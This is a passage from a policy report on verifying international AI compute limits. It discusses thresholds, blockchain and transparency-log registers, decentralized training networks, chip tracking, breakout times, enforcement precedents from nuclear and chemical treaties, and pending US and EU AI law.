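In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) describes how inference further weakens the link between training compute and ability. A model can make many attempts at a problem or reason at length before it answers. With these methods, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP may have an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass. A compute counter would correctly report 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. Ansari also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to stay under a threshold, such as fine-tuning an existing model,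 reusing parts of one or expanding a smaller one.

Defenders of thresholds reply that the number is meant to select training runs for closer scrutiny, not to measure danger, which safety tests and monitoring after release can assess. Ansari accepts this role for thresholds but thinks inference needs separate rules. In Ansari's account, Hooker is more critical and argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, while Erben and colleagues propose a method for updating the EU's threshold as technology changes.

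The reply is convincing for a law like the EU's, where crossing the threshold brings duties to test and report. If a harmless model crosses it, the developer does some unnecessary work. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious failure, but regulators can reduce that risk by lowering the threshold and examining more models.

A treaty that bans training runs above a limit can't use this defence, because the number alone decides what is allowed. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a run at the limit could produce a model that would once have taken 8 × 10^25 FLOP. To keep the treaty's original effect, the parties would have to cut the limit to 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. Changing the number in the proof system would be easy, but rival states would have to agree on it first. A lower training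 limit would also still not cover abilities that come from inference.

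## What does a public blockchain add to an ordinary register?

A database in a regulator's office could store every commitment and proof with its arrival date. A blockchain is worth its extra cost and publicity only if it prevents tampering that a simpler register would allow.

Suppose a trainer in state A says it committed to its records on 1 March. State B's verifier announced its random sample on 2 March, and says the commitment only arrived on 3 March. If the verifier is right, the trainer knew the sample before committing and could have written its records to fit. How this dispute is settled depends on the kind of register used.

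### Four kinds of register

A regulator who runs a database can change, delay or omit any entry, and decides who may read the database. Signed and dated receipts would protect the trainer if the regulator later lost the trainer's entry. They wouldn't protect state B, because state A's regulator and trainer could agree to backdate a receipt. Inside one country, courts and auditors can deal with this, but B has no reason to trust A's courts.

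With a *log signed by several states*, the states might sign a Merkle root of all the entries each day. Neither A nor B could then change an old entry, because the other would hold a signed copy of the root. Only the signers need to see the log. The main weakness is that a state can refuse to sign. If B refused on 1 March, the trainer would have trouble proving that it had tried to commit. If signatures from any five of seven states were enough, B could not block the log alone, but any three states together still could, and A and B would first have to agree on the other five.

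A *transparency log* has a single operator whom outsiders can check. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of web certificates, which certify that an encryption key belongs to a particular website. A website's owner can search the logs for certificates they didn't request. *Aegon* (Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan, 2026) applies the same design to licences for web content. The operator keeps an ordinary database and regularly publishes a signed Merkle root, and an auditor can request the hashes that connect any entry to the root.

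An auditor can also check that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose the log in the eight-record example had four records on Monday and eight on Tuesday. Monday's root was h1234, and Tuesday's is H(h1234, h5678). Once the operator sends h5678, anyone who kept Monday's root can confirm that the first four records haven't changed.

Baskaran and colleagues write that this gives the same verifiability as a blockchain at the speed of a database, but they treat the operator as a trusted party. Their claim is too strong for two rival states, because the operator can still refuse an entry and could keep two versions of the log, one to show A and one to show B. A and B can easily detect two versions by comparing their 32-byte roots, but a refusal is harder to prove.

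A *public blockchain* has no single operator who can refuse the entry, and the trainer can send it to any of thousands of computers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* calls this censorship resistance and considers it the most distinctive feature of blockchains. Everyone also sees the same order of blocks. Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, but some other chains have had several.

Blockchains can also be altered, and they don't always treat transactions equally. In 2016, after a thief drained an investment fund on Ethereum, most users switched to a version of the chain that reversed the theft. In 2022, after the United States sanctioned a service called Tornado Cash, for a time the firms assembling most of Ethereum's blocks left out the service's transactions. Those transactions still went through, but later.

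| Register | Who can change an old entry | Who can delay or omit a new one | Who can read it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator's database | The regulator | The regulator | Anyone the regulator admits |
| Log signed by several states | Enough signers acting together | Any signer, or a blocking group | The signers |
| Transparency log | The operator, but anyone with an old root can detect it | The operator | Usually everyone |
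| Public blockchain | Most of its users, in full view | Those who assemble blocks, usually for a short time | Everyone |
| Rollup | Whoever can replace its contract | Its operator, until users can go around it | Everyone, if the operator publishes the data |

A jointly signed log gives A and B most of what they need, and a blockchain mainly adds a way to record an entry that one state refuses to sign. The states could therefore keep their own log and have a trainer post the hash of any refused entry on a public chain. An older alternative to the chain is to print hashes in a newspaper. In 1995 a company called Surety began printing a weekly hash of its customers' records in the *New York Times*, which fixed the records' dates about as firmly as a blockchain would.

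### An accurate record of a false claim

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* says one of the field's misconceptions is that recording a model's history on a blockchain makes the model trustworthy. A blockchain preserves a false statement about training data just as well as a true one. In the survey's example, someone uses a camera that signs its photographs to photograph an AI-generated picture on a good monitor, and the camera signs the result as a genuine photograph. A trainer could similarly post hashes of invented training records to a blockchain.

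The best reply is that the blockchain only has to establish the time and order of the entries, while a proof shows that their content is right. In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a hash-chained training ledger. They say it shows that nobody has altered the records, but not that the training was correct. In the 1 March dispute, a blockchain could show that the trainer's 32-byte commitment came before the sample. The entry alone wouldn't show that the sampled step followed the committed procedure, but a zero-knowledge proof could.

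This reply is sound, but it applies to any register that both sides accept as a record of time and order. It supports using a blockchain only where they can't agree on an ordinary register.

Srivastava and colleagues and Peigné and colleagues have both made the training of smaller models exactly repeatable, so the survey goes too far in claiming that randomness in training makes it infeasible, "even in principle", to check a model's weights against the training process. But the survey is right that knowing a model's training data doesn't tell anyone how the model will behave, and that no general method can find a hidden behaviour even with access to the weights. A dated proof can support the claim that a run stayed below 10^25 FLOP, but not the claim that the model is safe.

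### What a public record gives away

By default, anyone can read the data on a public blockchain. Peigné and colleagues' records reveal information about a model's size, which a regulator can keep confidential but which any competitor or intelligence service could read on a public blockchain.

The timing of entries reveals more than their contents. Suppose the trainer of a model like Llama 3 405B posted its running total after every step. With 100,000 steps in 70 days, an entry would appear about once a minute, and the total would rise by 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP each time. Anyone could then work out the speed of the cluster:

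3.8 × 10^20 FLOP ÷ 60.5 seconds ≈ 6.3 × 10^18 FLOP per second

An H100 running at 40% of its peak does about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so the trainer must have about 16,000 of them. A rival could also see when the run started and guess from the declared limit when it would end. Three days without entries would suggest a breakdown. A military laboratory's first entry might reveal that its cluster exists.

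Batching would hide most of this. Each trainer could send its running totals privately to the verifier and post only a hiding commitment on a fixed schedule, even when it was not training. If a rollup combined all the trainers' commitments, outsiders would see one root per period and could not tell which trainers were active. The trainers could publish the totals six months later, when competitors would have less use for them.

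Less frequent entries reveal less but make checking more expensive. Under the cheapest storage plan, the trainer can delete its weights after 100 steps, or about 100 minutes of training, once it has answered any challenges. With weekly entries, it would have to keep 8.1 petabytes of weights from 10,000 steps. It could also do another 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP before the next entry was due. Having every trainer post an entry each hour, with idle trainers posting dummy entries of the same size, would avoid both problems.

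The permit schemes can make only limited use of this kind of concealment, because Aguirre wants outsiders to be able to count the computation and Buterin relies on everyone seeing the signatures.

### The price of a check on Ethereum

A smart contract can check a short proof, but it could not recheck the training. Ethereum adds a block only every 12 seconds, and its blocks average kilobytes in size, according to Witt, Teles Fortes and colleagues (2024) in *Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence*. Most blockchains also calculate only in whole numbers, while AI training uses floating-point numbers.

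The main part of checking a Groth16 proof, one of the smallest kinds of zkSNARK, costs 181,000 gas under the prices that Ethereum adopted in 2019. The basic transaction fee, the data and the storage of a new root bring the total to about 240,000 gas, roughly as much as 11 simple transfers. If gas costs a billionth of an ether and an ether costs $3,000, that is 72 cents. An hourly entry would then cost about $6,300 a year, or about $315,000 if gas were 50 times as expensive. Even the higher figure is about 0.3% of the cost of a $100 million training run.

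Peigné and colleagues expect to combine many step proofs into a single zkSTARK of about 200 kilobytes, roughly a thousand times the size of the smallest zkSNARKs. Posting it on Ethereum would take 3.2 to 8 million gas for the data alone. That is only $10 to $24 at the same prices, but the proof would take up a large share of a block. Rollups usually avoid this by producing a small zkSNARK which shows that the large proof is valid, and the RISC Zero zkVM can do the same. If the small proof uses Groth16, however, it needs a trusted setup, which creates difficulties between rival states.

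The states may not need the contract to check the proof, because State B can download the 200-kilobyte file and check it on its own computer with software it has inspected. The blockchain then only has to hold the proof's hash. Checking on the chain is worthwhile when a contract has to act on the result, for example by releasing the next permit.

### Who controls the rollup, and who controls the chain

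A rollup would lower the fees, but the states would have to trust more people, because one company usually decides the order of entries. Su and colleagues measured OVIG's costs on a test network for Base, a rollup run by the American company Coinbase. A Chinese laboratory would have little reason to trust Coinbase to report when an entry arrived. The laboratory could bypass Coinbase by submitting the entry through Ethereum, but this can take hours, and a few hours might matter in the 1 March dispute.

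Upgrade keys are a more serious problem. The developers of a rollup usually keep the power to replace its contract, often through a small committee, so that they can fix bugs. Anyone with enough of the keys could install a contract that accepts a false root. Destroying the keys would remove that danger, but it would be reckless because researchers keep finding bugs in zkVMs. A and B could require both sides to sign any change, but they would then be relying on each other's signatures, as in the jointly signed log, and either could block an urgent repair.

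The data behind the roots can also disappear. Rollups on Ethereum mostly post their data in "blobs", which the network's computers delete after about 18 days. The chain permanently keeps a commitment to each blob but not its contents. An inspector who wanted to check in 2032 what a trainer had posted in 2029 would need a complete archive, so each state should keep one.

Using Ethereum directly would avoid the rollup's operator and keys, but states would still have to consider who controls Ethereum. Witt and colleagues counted almost a million validators, the accounts that vote on new blocks, each with a deposit of at least 32 ether. A state that bought a third of the deposited ether, worth about $32 billion at $3,000 per ether, could stop the chain from finalising blocks. With more than half, it could block a rival's entries. Buying that much would be conspicuous and drive up the price, but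 a great power could afford it. Some smaller chains are easier to capture, and Xia and colleagues mention known takeover risks in EOSIO, Steem and TRON.

According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, builders use trusted computing for nearly half of Ethereum's blocks, so even a public blockchain relies partly on hardware that rival states might distrust. A compromised chip could delay a new entry but couldn't rewrite an old one.

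There is little evidence on whether governments would accept a chain they don't control, and the question is largely political. China has banned cryptocurrency trading and mining since 2021, so it is hard to imagine Ethereum having an official role there. States seem more likely to agree to a log they sign themselves, and perhaps to tolerate a public chain as a backup.

### Networks that already train AI through a blockchain

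Several companies already use blockchains to coordinate AI training by strangers over the internet. The companies do this mainly to pool computing power, but they have had to deal with contributors who might cheat.

The largest well-documented example is a language model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join through the Bittensor blockchain. At least 70 participants did, with about 17 contributing to a typical round. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. By the European Commission's formula, it took

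6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about a twentieth of the EU threshold. 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a larger, 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025, but its announcement doesn't show that a blockchain coordinated or checked the work.

Very little of Covenant-72B's training took place on the chain. Participants trained separately for about 20 minutes at a time, compressed their proposed changes to the weights, and uploaded them to ordinary cloud storage. A program called a validator tested some of the changes on small batches of text and raised a participant's score if its change improved the model's predictions. Each participant had its own portion of the data. If a change helped more with random text than with the participant's assigned text, the validator gave the participant a negative score, since it had probably copied someone else's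 work. The software also scaled down unusually large changes so that no participant could dominate a round.

Nous Research, an American AI company, puts a little more on the chain. Its *Democratizing AI* describes a contract on the Solana blockchain that keeps the list of participants, tracks the stage of the run, and supplies the random numbers used to assign data and choose witnesses. The witnesses report whose results they received. For speed, Nous has them use a compact format that occasionally lists a result that never arrived. To detect false work, several machines do the same task and their answers are compared within a tolerance, but Nous describes practical verification as "still an open problem". The version of its 40-billion-parameter model, Consilience, that Lidin and colleagues tested had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. Only approved participants could take part in the training.

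Gensyn, a company building a market for machine-learning work, uses a dispute game in its system Verde. The supplier's result stands unless a challenger objects. If one does, the two narrow their disagreement to a single step, and a neutral referee reruns only that step. If each round halves the search, they need about 17 rounds to find the first disputed step out of 100,000. The referee does little work, but the challenger needs the data and enough computing power to repeat the training. In December 2025 Gensyn reported that users of its test network had trained more than two million models, but it did not give the models' sizes. Binance's *Gensyn's Vision* says the full network opened in April 2026 with a prediction market, and lists "auditable training" as a product still to be built.

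The company Prime Intellect also limited training of its 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 to approved participants. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the company later used more than 800 machines for reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model, but trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the leading models.

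Covenant-72B is good evidence that payment can attract strangers with expensive hardware, and that a simple test of usefulness can filter their work well enough to produce a decent model. It is weak evidence that this approach could verify compliance with a treaty, because the validator measures only whether a change improved the model. A participant could still score well if it used ten times the declared compute, or trained on forbidden texts as well as its assigned ones. The validator also needs to see the model, the data and the proposed changes, which a frontier company would want to hide.

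The rewards, like OVIG's deposits, influence only participants who care about the money. A company with a secret training run worth billions, or a state that thinks its security depends on one, would willingly give up a small amount in tokens.

Using a blockchain also hasn't ended arguments over who is in charge. In April 2026 Covenant AI left Bittensor, saying that the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves still controlled it and had taken punitive action against the company. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Bittensor's token fell 15%. Steeves denied that he could suspend the subnet payments in dispute, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Two rival states would want to settle who controls a public network before they put a treaty's records on it.

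## Can undeclared compute be found, and who enforces the rules?

A valid proof about a declared run can't rule out a second, undeclared run in another building. More proofs don't help, because the trainer chooses which runs to report.

Baker and colleagues therefore treat undeclared compute as a separate problem with two parts. Known data centres have to account for how their chips are used, and states need evidence that nobody is hiding other data centres or large, scattered collections of chips.

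### Counting chip-hours

Compute accounting deals with known data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did and lets the verifier check the entries. The data centre then adds up the chip-hours to show that too few are unexplained for a forbidden run to have taken place.

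Suppose a state has 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a treaty bans runs above 10^25 FLOP, and the verifier can account for 95% of the chip-hours in a 90-day period. The other 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips running all the time. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so at 40% of peak speed these chips could perform

5,000 × (7.8 × 10^6) × 0.4 × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

That is enough for a forbidden run. The verifier would have to account for about 97% of the hours to rule one out, or about 99% if it cautiously assumed that the chips could run at peak speed.

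The unexplained hours are only one part of the sum. Some of the explained hours may be false, since the verifier reruns only a sample of the declared work. Even after 300 clean checks, about 1% of that work could be false, which leaves room for the equivalent of 950 chips. The register may also be incomplete. If it could be missing as many as 3,000 chips, the full account looks like this:

| Possible source of hidden compute | Equivalent number of H100s | FLOP in 90 days |
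| --- | --- | --- |
| Unexplained hours on registered chips | 5,000 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| False entries that the samples missed | 950 | 2.9 × 10^24 |
| Chips missing from the register | 3,000 | 9.2 × 10^24 |
| Total | 8,950 | 2.8 × 10^25 |

Better proofs and more reruns can shrink the first two rows. They have no effect on the third.

The required precision also depends on how many chips a state has. With a million H100s instead of 100,000, the verifier would have to account for 99.7% of the hours to rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP. Unexplained hours also add up over longer runs. In the original example, 5% of a year's chip-hours would supply about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Compute accounting is therefore much better at enforcing a high limit on a small stock of chips than a low limit on a large stock.

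### Explaining the hours

Rerunning work is the most direct way to check a registry, but it requires a computer that both sides trust. A verifier could instead try to recognise training from external signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that software has done this with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The data came from cooperative settings, and researchers haven't systematically tested the method against an operator who disguises the work. Scher and Thiergart expect workloads to be difficult to classify when the operator is a state, though temporary access to the code would help the verifier learn what honest work looks like.

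They are more hopeful about limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but a slow connection to the outside. Such a group of H100s could perform about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, a twenty-fifth of the limit in the example. To train a larger model, the groups would have to exchange gradients. For Llama 3 405B, a gradient in a 16-bit format takes up about 810 gigabytes. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second link would take 1.8 hours, so sending one at each of 100,000 training steps would take about 20 years. A chatbot's answers are only text and would easily fit through the same link.

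Scher and Thiergart think a bandwidth limit would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access to the chips. But better training methods could weaken the limit by reducing the communication that training needs. For example, the participants who trained Covenant-72B compressed their updates and exchanged them only about every 20 minutes. A treaty body would therefore have to review the limit regularly.

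### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for secret data centres. A hidden building may be hard to find, and several small sites can work together as one large one, but chips pass through a narrow supply chain that governments can monitor. In a later talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories make all the main processor parts for AI chips. If this estimate, which Scher called speculative, is roughly right, inspectors could register nearly every new chip as it left the factory.

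Chips already in use are harder to find. Large sites are easier to spot than small ones because they use so much electricity. One H100 uses about as much as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. Companies also tend to announce their large sites. Scher is much less sure that small sites could be found. The treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted would cover any group of chips equivalent to eight H100s, which cost roughly $200,000 to $300,000. Each government would require its own citizens and companies to report these groups of chips, and other governments would have to check that it had enforced this rule.

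The lower the compute limit, the smaller the site that could exceed it. About 3,250 H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, using as much electricity as a large village. A run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time would need ten times as many chips and would be much easier to notice.

Once a chip is registered, the verifier has to know that it hasn't moved. Inspectors could count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. MIRI's *Summary* compares this to inspections under the START nuclear treaties and says states could begin inspections almost immediately. The obstacle is political, because the inspectors have to enter the data centres.

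Another option is to estimate a chip's location remotely by timing its replies to servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives ten milliseconds after the server sent its message, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. The chip's owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer than it is. Combining the limits from several servers can narrow down the area.

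Each chip signs its answers with a private key. Scher and Thiergart consider key extraction the main security problem, because someone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. Even a genuine answer shows only the chip's location, not what work it is doing.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that a state can use satellite images and spying to track, in broad terms, a rival's investment in chips and power. But it can't reliably learn what the rival's computers are calculating without the rival's cooperation.

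Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. They assume that training will lose little efficiency when spread across many sites, so their plan also covers small data centres. The plan requires simple verification devices in data centres and a separate data centre, inspected by both sides, for confidential checks.

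Scher and Thiergart sound more optimistic about an early agreement, saying verification is probably feasible "even if it is needed very soon". They also say most of the methods need years of research. These statements are compatible because inspectors with enough access can often replace missing technology. But the studies aren't fully independent, since Scher also worked on the Oxford report.

### Smuggled chips, old chips and scattered sites

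A register made at the factory is useful only if someone can track the chips after they are sold. Ansari points out that export controls depend on governments being able to do this, but don't provide a way to detect chips that reach a forbidden buyer through a third country.

Enforcement can take much longer than a training run, which is about 70 days for a model like Llama 3 405B. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that American officials spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, on suspicion of smuggling. The case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. About a year later, on 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them.

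Legal sales also make the register harder to maintain. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. If they were all about as fast as an H100, losing track of 0.4% of them would leave enough untracked chips for a 10^25 FLOP training run in 90 days.

Location checks are starting to spread for commercial reasons. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Members of Congress were also trying to add parts of several chip-export bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill.

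Older chips are slower, but enough of them could do the same run. The A100, the generation before the H100, has about a third of the H100's peak speed, so the run would take about 10,300 A100s. A register would therefore have to include older chips, and it would need evidence that chips listed as scrapped no longer work. MIRI thinks that ordinary processors and most gaming chips are too weak to matter for now, but that states will have to widen the register as training methods improve.

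Small collections of chips matter more when training can be spread over many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. Covenant-72B, which was trained over ordinary internet connections, stayed far below the EU threshold, but a state could connect its own sites with much faster cables. A careful verifier would count all unexplained chips together, wherever they were.

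### A failed proof, a missing proof and a refusal

Suppose the verifier finds a problem with a declared run. Its response should depend on what happened, because an honest trainer could cause some of these problems by accident. No existing treaty sets out a procedure, but a reasonable one might look like this:

| Event | Possible innocent cause | First response | If the problem continues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
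| The proof fails | A chip error or a software bug | Rerun the disputed step on hardware that both sides trust | Treat the declaration as false, and fine the trainer |
| The proof doesn't arrive | A breakdown or lost records | Allow a short extension, then charge daily fines | Restrict cloud access and new chips |
| The trainer refuses to take part | Fear of exposing secrets | Offer another confidential method | Presume a violation and begin treaty measures |

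If a trainer can't prove a declared run that used 16,000 H100s for 70 days, the verifier also has to move those GPU-hours to the "unexplained" row of the compute account. This adds about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of possible hidden compute, even if the trainer only lost its files.

A treaty needs a separate rule for trainers that refuse to provide a proof, because they could otherwise avoid failing one by never submitting it. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could presume that a party refusing to cooperate has broken the main rule, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The treaty could also make refusal itself a violation. The verifier would then not have to prove what the trainer was hiding.

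Within one country, fines are the obvious first penalty. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would allow fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). At the lower rate, a 90-day violation would cost $180 million, which a company might simply pay if it expected to earn billions from the model.

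Losing access to computers would hurt a trainer more. A government can order cloud companies to stop serving the trainer, or stop chipmakers from supplying it. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centres, which had been a gap in its export controls. But a trainer that already owns enough chips can finish its run without cloud services or new chips.

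Chips that need regular permits to run would close this gap, because they would stop working when the permits stopped. But a bug in the proof software could then shut down an honest trainer's data centre.

States can enforce the rules against each other with measures ranging from sanctions to the use of force. Scher's draft treaty includes challenge inspections, in which one state can demand that inspectors visit a suspicious site in another. Scher also considers measures against states that break the rules or stay outside the treaty, up to destroying their AI infrastructure. Threatening such destruction could start a war, so states would want very good evidence before carrying out the threat.

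### Inspection without force

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare a state's nuclear material with its declarations, much as chips are compared with declared work in a compute account. The agency has no army, but it can report a discrepancy to the UN Security Council.

In 1992 the IAEA's analysis of North Korean samples suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked to inspect two more sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A deal with the United States then froze its plutonium production from 1994 to 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, about 14 years after the inspectors had found the problem. Other governments used that time to negotiate the freeze, but they didn't stop North Korea from building a bomb.

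The Chemical Weapons Convention has had a similar problem with declarations. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, and inspectors oversaw the removal and destruction of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it declared. Investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons again in 2017, and in 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights. The convention also allows members to request challenge inspections, but none did in its first 25 years, partly because a false accusation would be embarrassing.

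In Syria, inspection still removed a large declared stockpile, and in North Korea it gave other states evidence they could act on. But neither inspectorate could force a government to give up what it was determined to keep.

Ansari draws on the IAEA's experience to set a realistic standard for AI hardware. A chip or monitoring device doesn't have to be impossible to break into, as long as a break-in leaves evidence that inspectors can find, but someone must still be persuaded to act on that evidence.

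Scher also lists reasons why AI may be harder to control than weapons. Private companies do most AI development, the same systems are often both useful and dangerous, and many people don't yet regard AI as dangerous. Closing a large AI company would also cost a government far more income than destroying its nerve gas.

### Military exemptions, withdrawals and unlocked chips

Sceptics can point out that the computers most worth checking may be exempt from checks. The EU AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a treaty similarly exempted 10,000 H100s, those chips could perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and accounting for compute in the rest of the country would be of little use.

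In *AI Verification* (2026), Harack and colleagues assume that a treaty might have to cover secret military computing and look for methods that would protect the secrets. They suggest that a state publish commitments to its work and later bring the data to a very secure data centre that both sides oversee, much like Shavit's trusted cluster. They expect that even five years of work would allow only limited verification of rules on AI weapons. An armed force might still agree to prove that it hadn't trained a model above the limit, since this would reveal less than an inspection of the weapons.

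States can also leave a treaty. The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. A state that left an AI treaty would keep its chips, engineers and existing models. A permit system could not stop it from using any chips without locks.

The usual reply is that verification only has to reveal a violation early enough for other states to respond, not prevent it. The IAEA's standard agreements use this test, since their aim is "timely detection" of missing nuclear material.

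Whether this reply works depends on how long a violation takes. Arms control experts use the term "breakout time" for the period a state would need to build a bomb's worth of material after deciding to break the rules. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep this at a year or more. For training, breakout time is the amount of compute needed divided by the speed of the available chips:

| H100s available | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
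| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 hidden chips | 59 days | 1.6 years |
| 10,000 exempt military chips | 29 days | 9.6 months |
| 100,000 chips after an open withdrawal | 3 days | 29 days |

Other states would have a good chance of responding to a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP on 5,000 chips, because they could notice missing chips in several quarterly accounts and ask for an inspection well before training finished. If a state withdrew openly and did the same run on 100,000 chips, the others would have a month at most to respond, and sanctions rarely change a government's policy that quickly.

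A treaty could lengthen this time by limiting the number of fast chips, or by separating them into groups linked by slow connections, an arrangement that would take weeks of physical work to undo. Putting all the chips in monitored buildings would reveal a withdrawal immediately but wouldn't slow the training. The sceptics are therefore right that detection alone is weak protection against a state that already has a large, working cluster, but they are less convincing about a secret project that still has to acquire its chips and electricity.

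### The law in December 2026

The EU AI Act doesn't require cryptographic proof of training and still relies on compute figures that companies report themselves. Ansari found in April 2026 that the United States and the United Kingdom had no independent technical check either, and that none of the three jurisdictions could confirm that companies had disclosed all relevant runs.

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI in force. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump, but the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and focused mainly on measures such as safety audits. Several states have gone further. Tam's *United States* explains that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and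 report critical incidents since January 2026, and that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

Three bills in Congress would create a federal system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and mentions no requirement for cryptographic proof in any of them.

| Measure | Status | Main way of checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | In force | Company notifications, document requests and model evaluations |
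| FRONTIER Act | House bill, under revision | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Independent verification organisations, with government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies |

All three bills would give the government power to block dangerous models. The original FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The proposed SAFE AI Act includes civil penalties and emergency powers, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs,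 Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a voluntary declaration, on 9 November. The Next Web reported that it contains promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but no common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

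Some American proposals come closer to checking compute. A 2025 Senate bill (reproduced on Congress.wiki) calls for a plan that includes "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let a federal agency limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one of those inputs, so the agency might need a way to check how much a company had used. Most of the act's measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the agency could start setting these limits in mid-2028, about a year before Peigné and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept.
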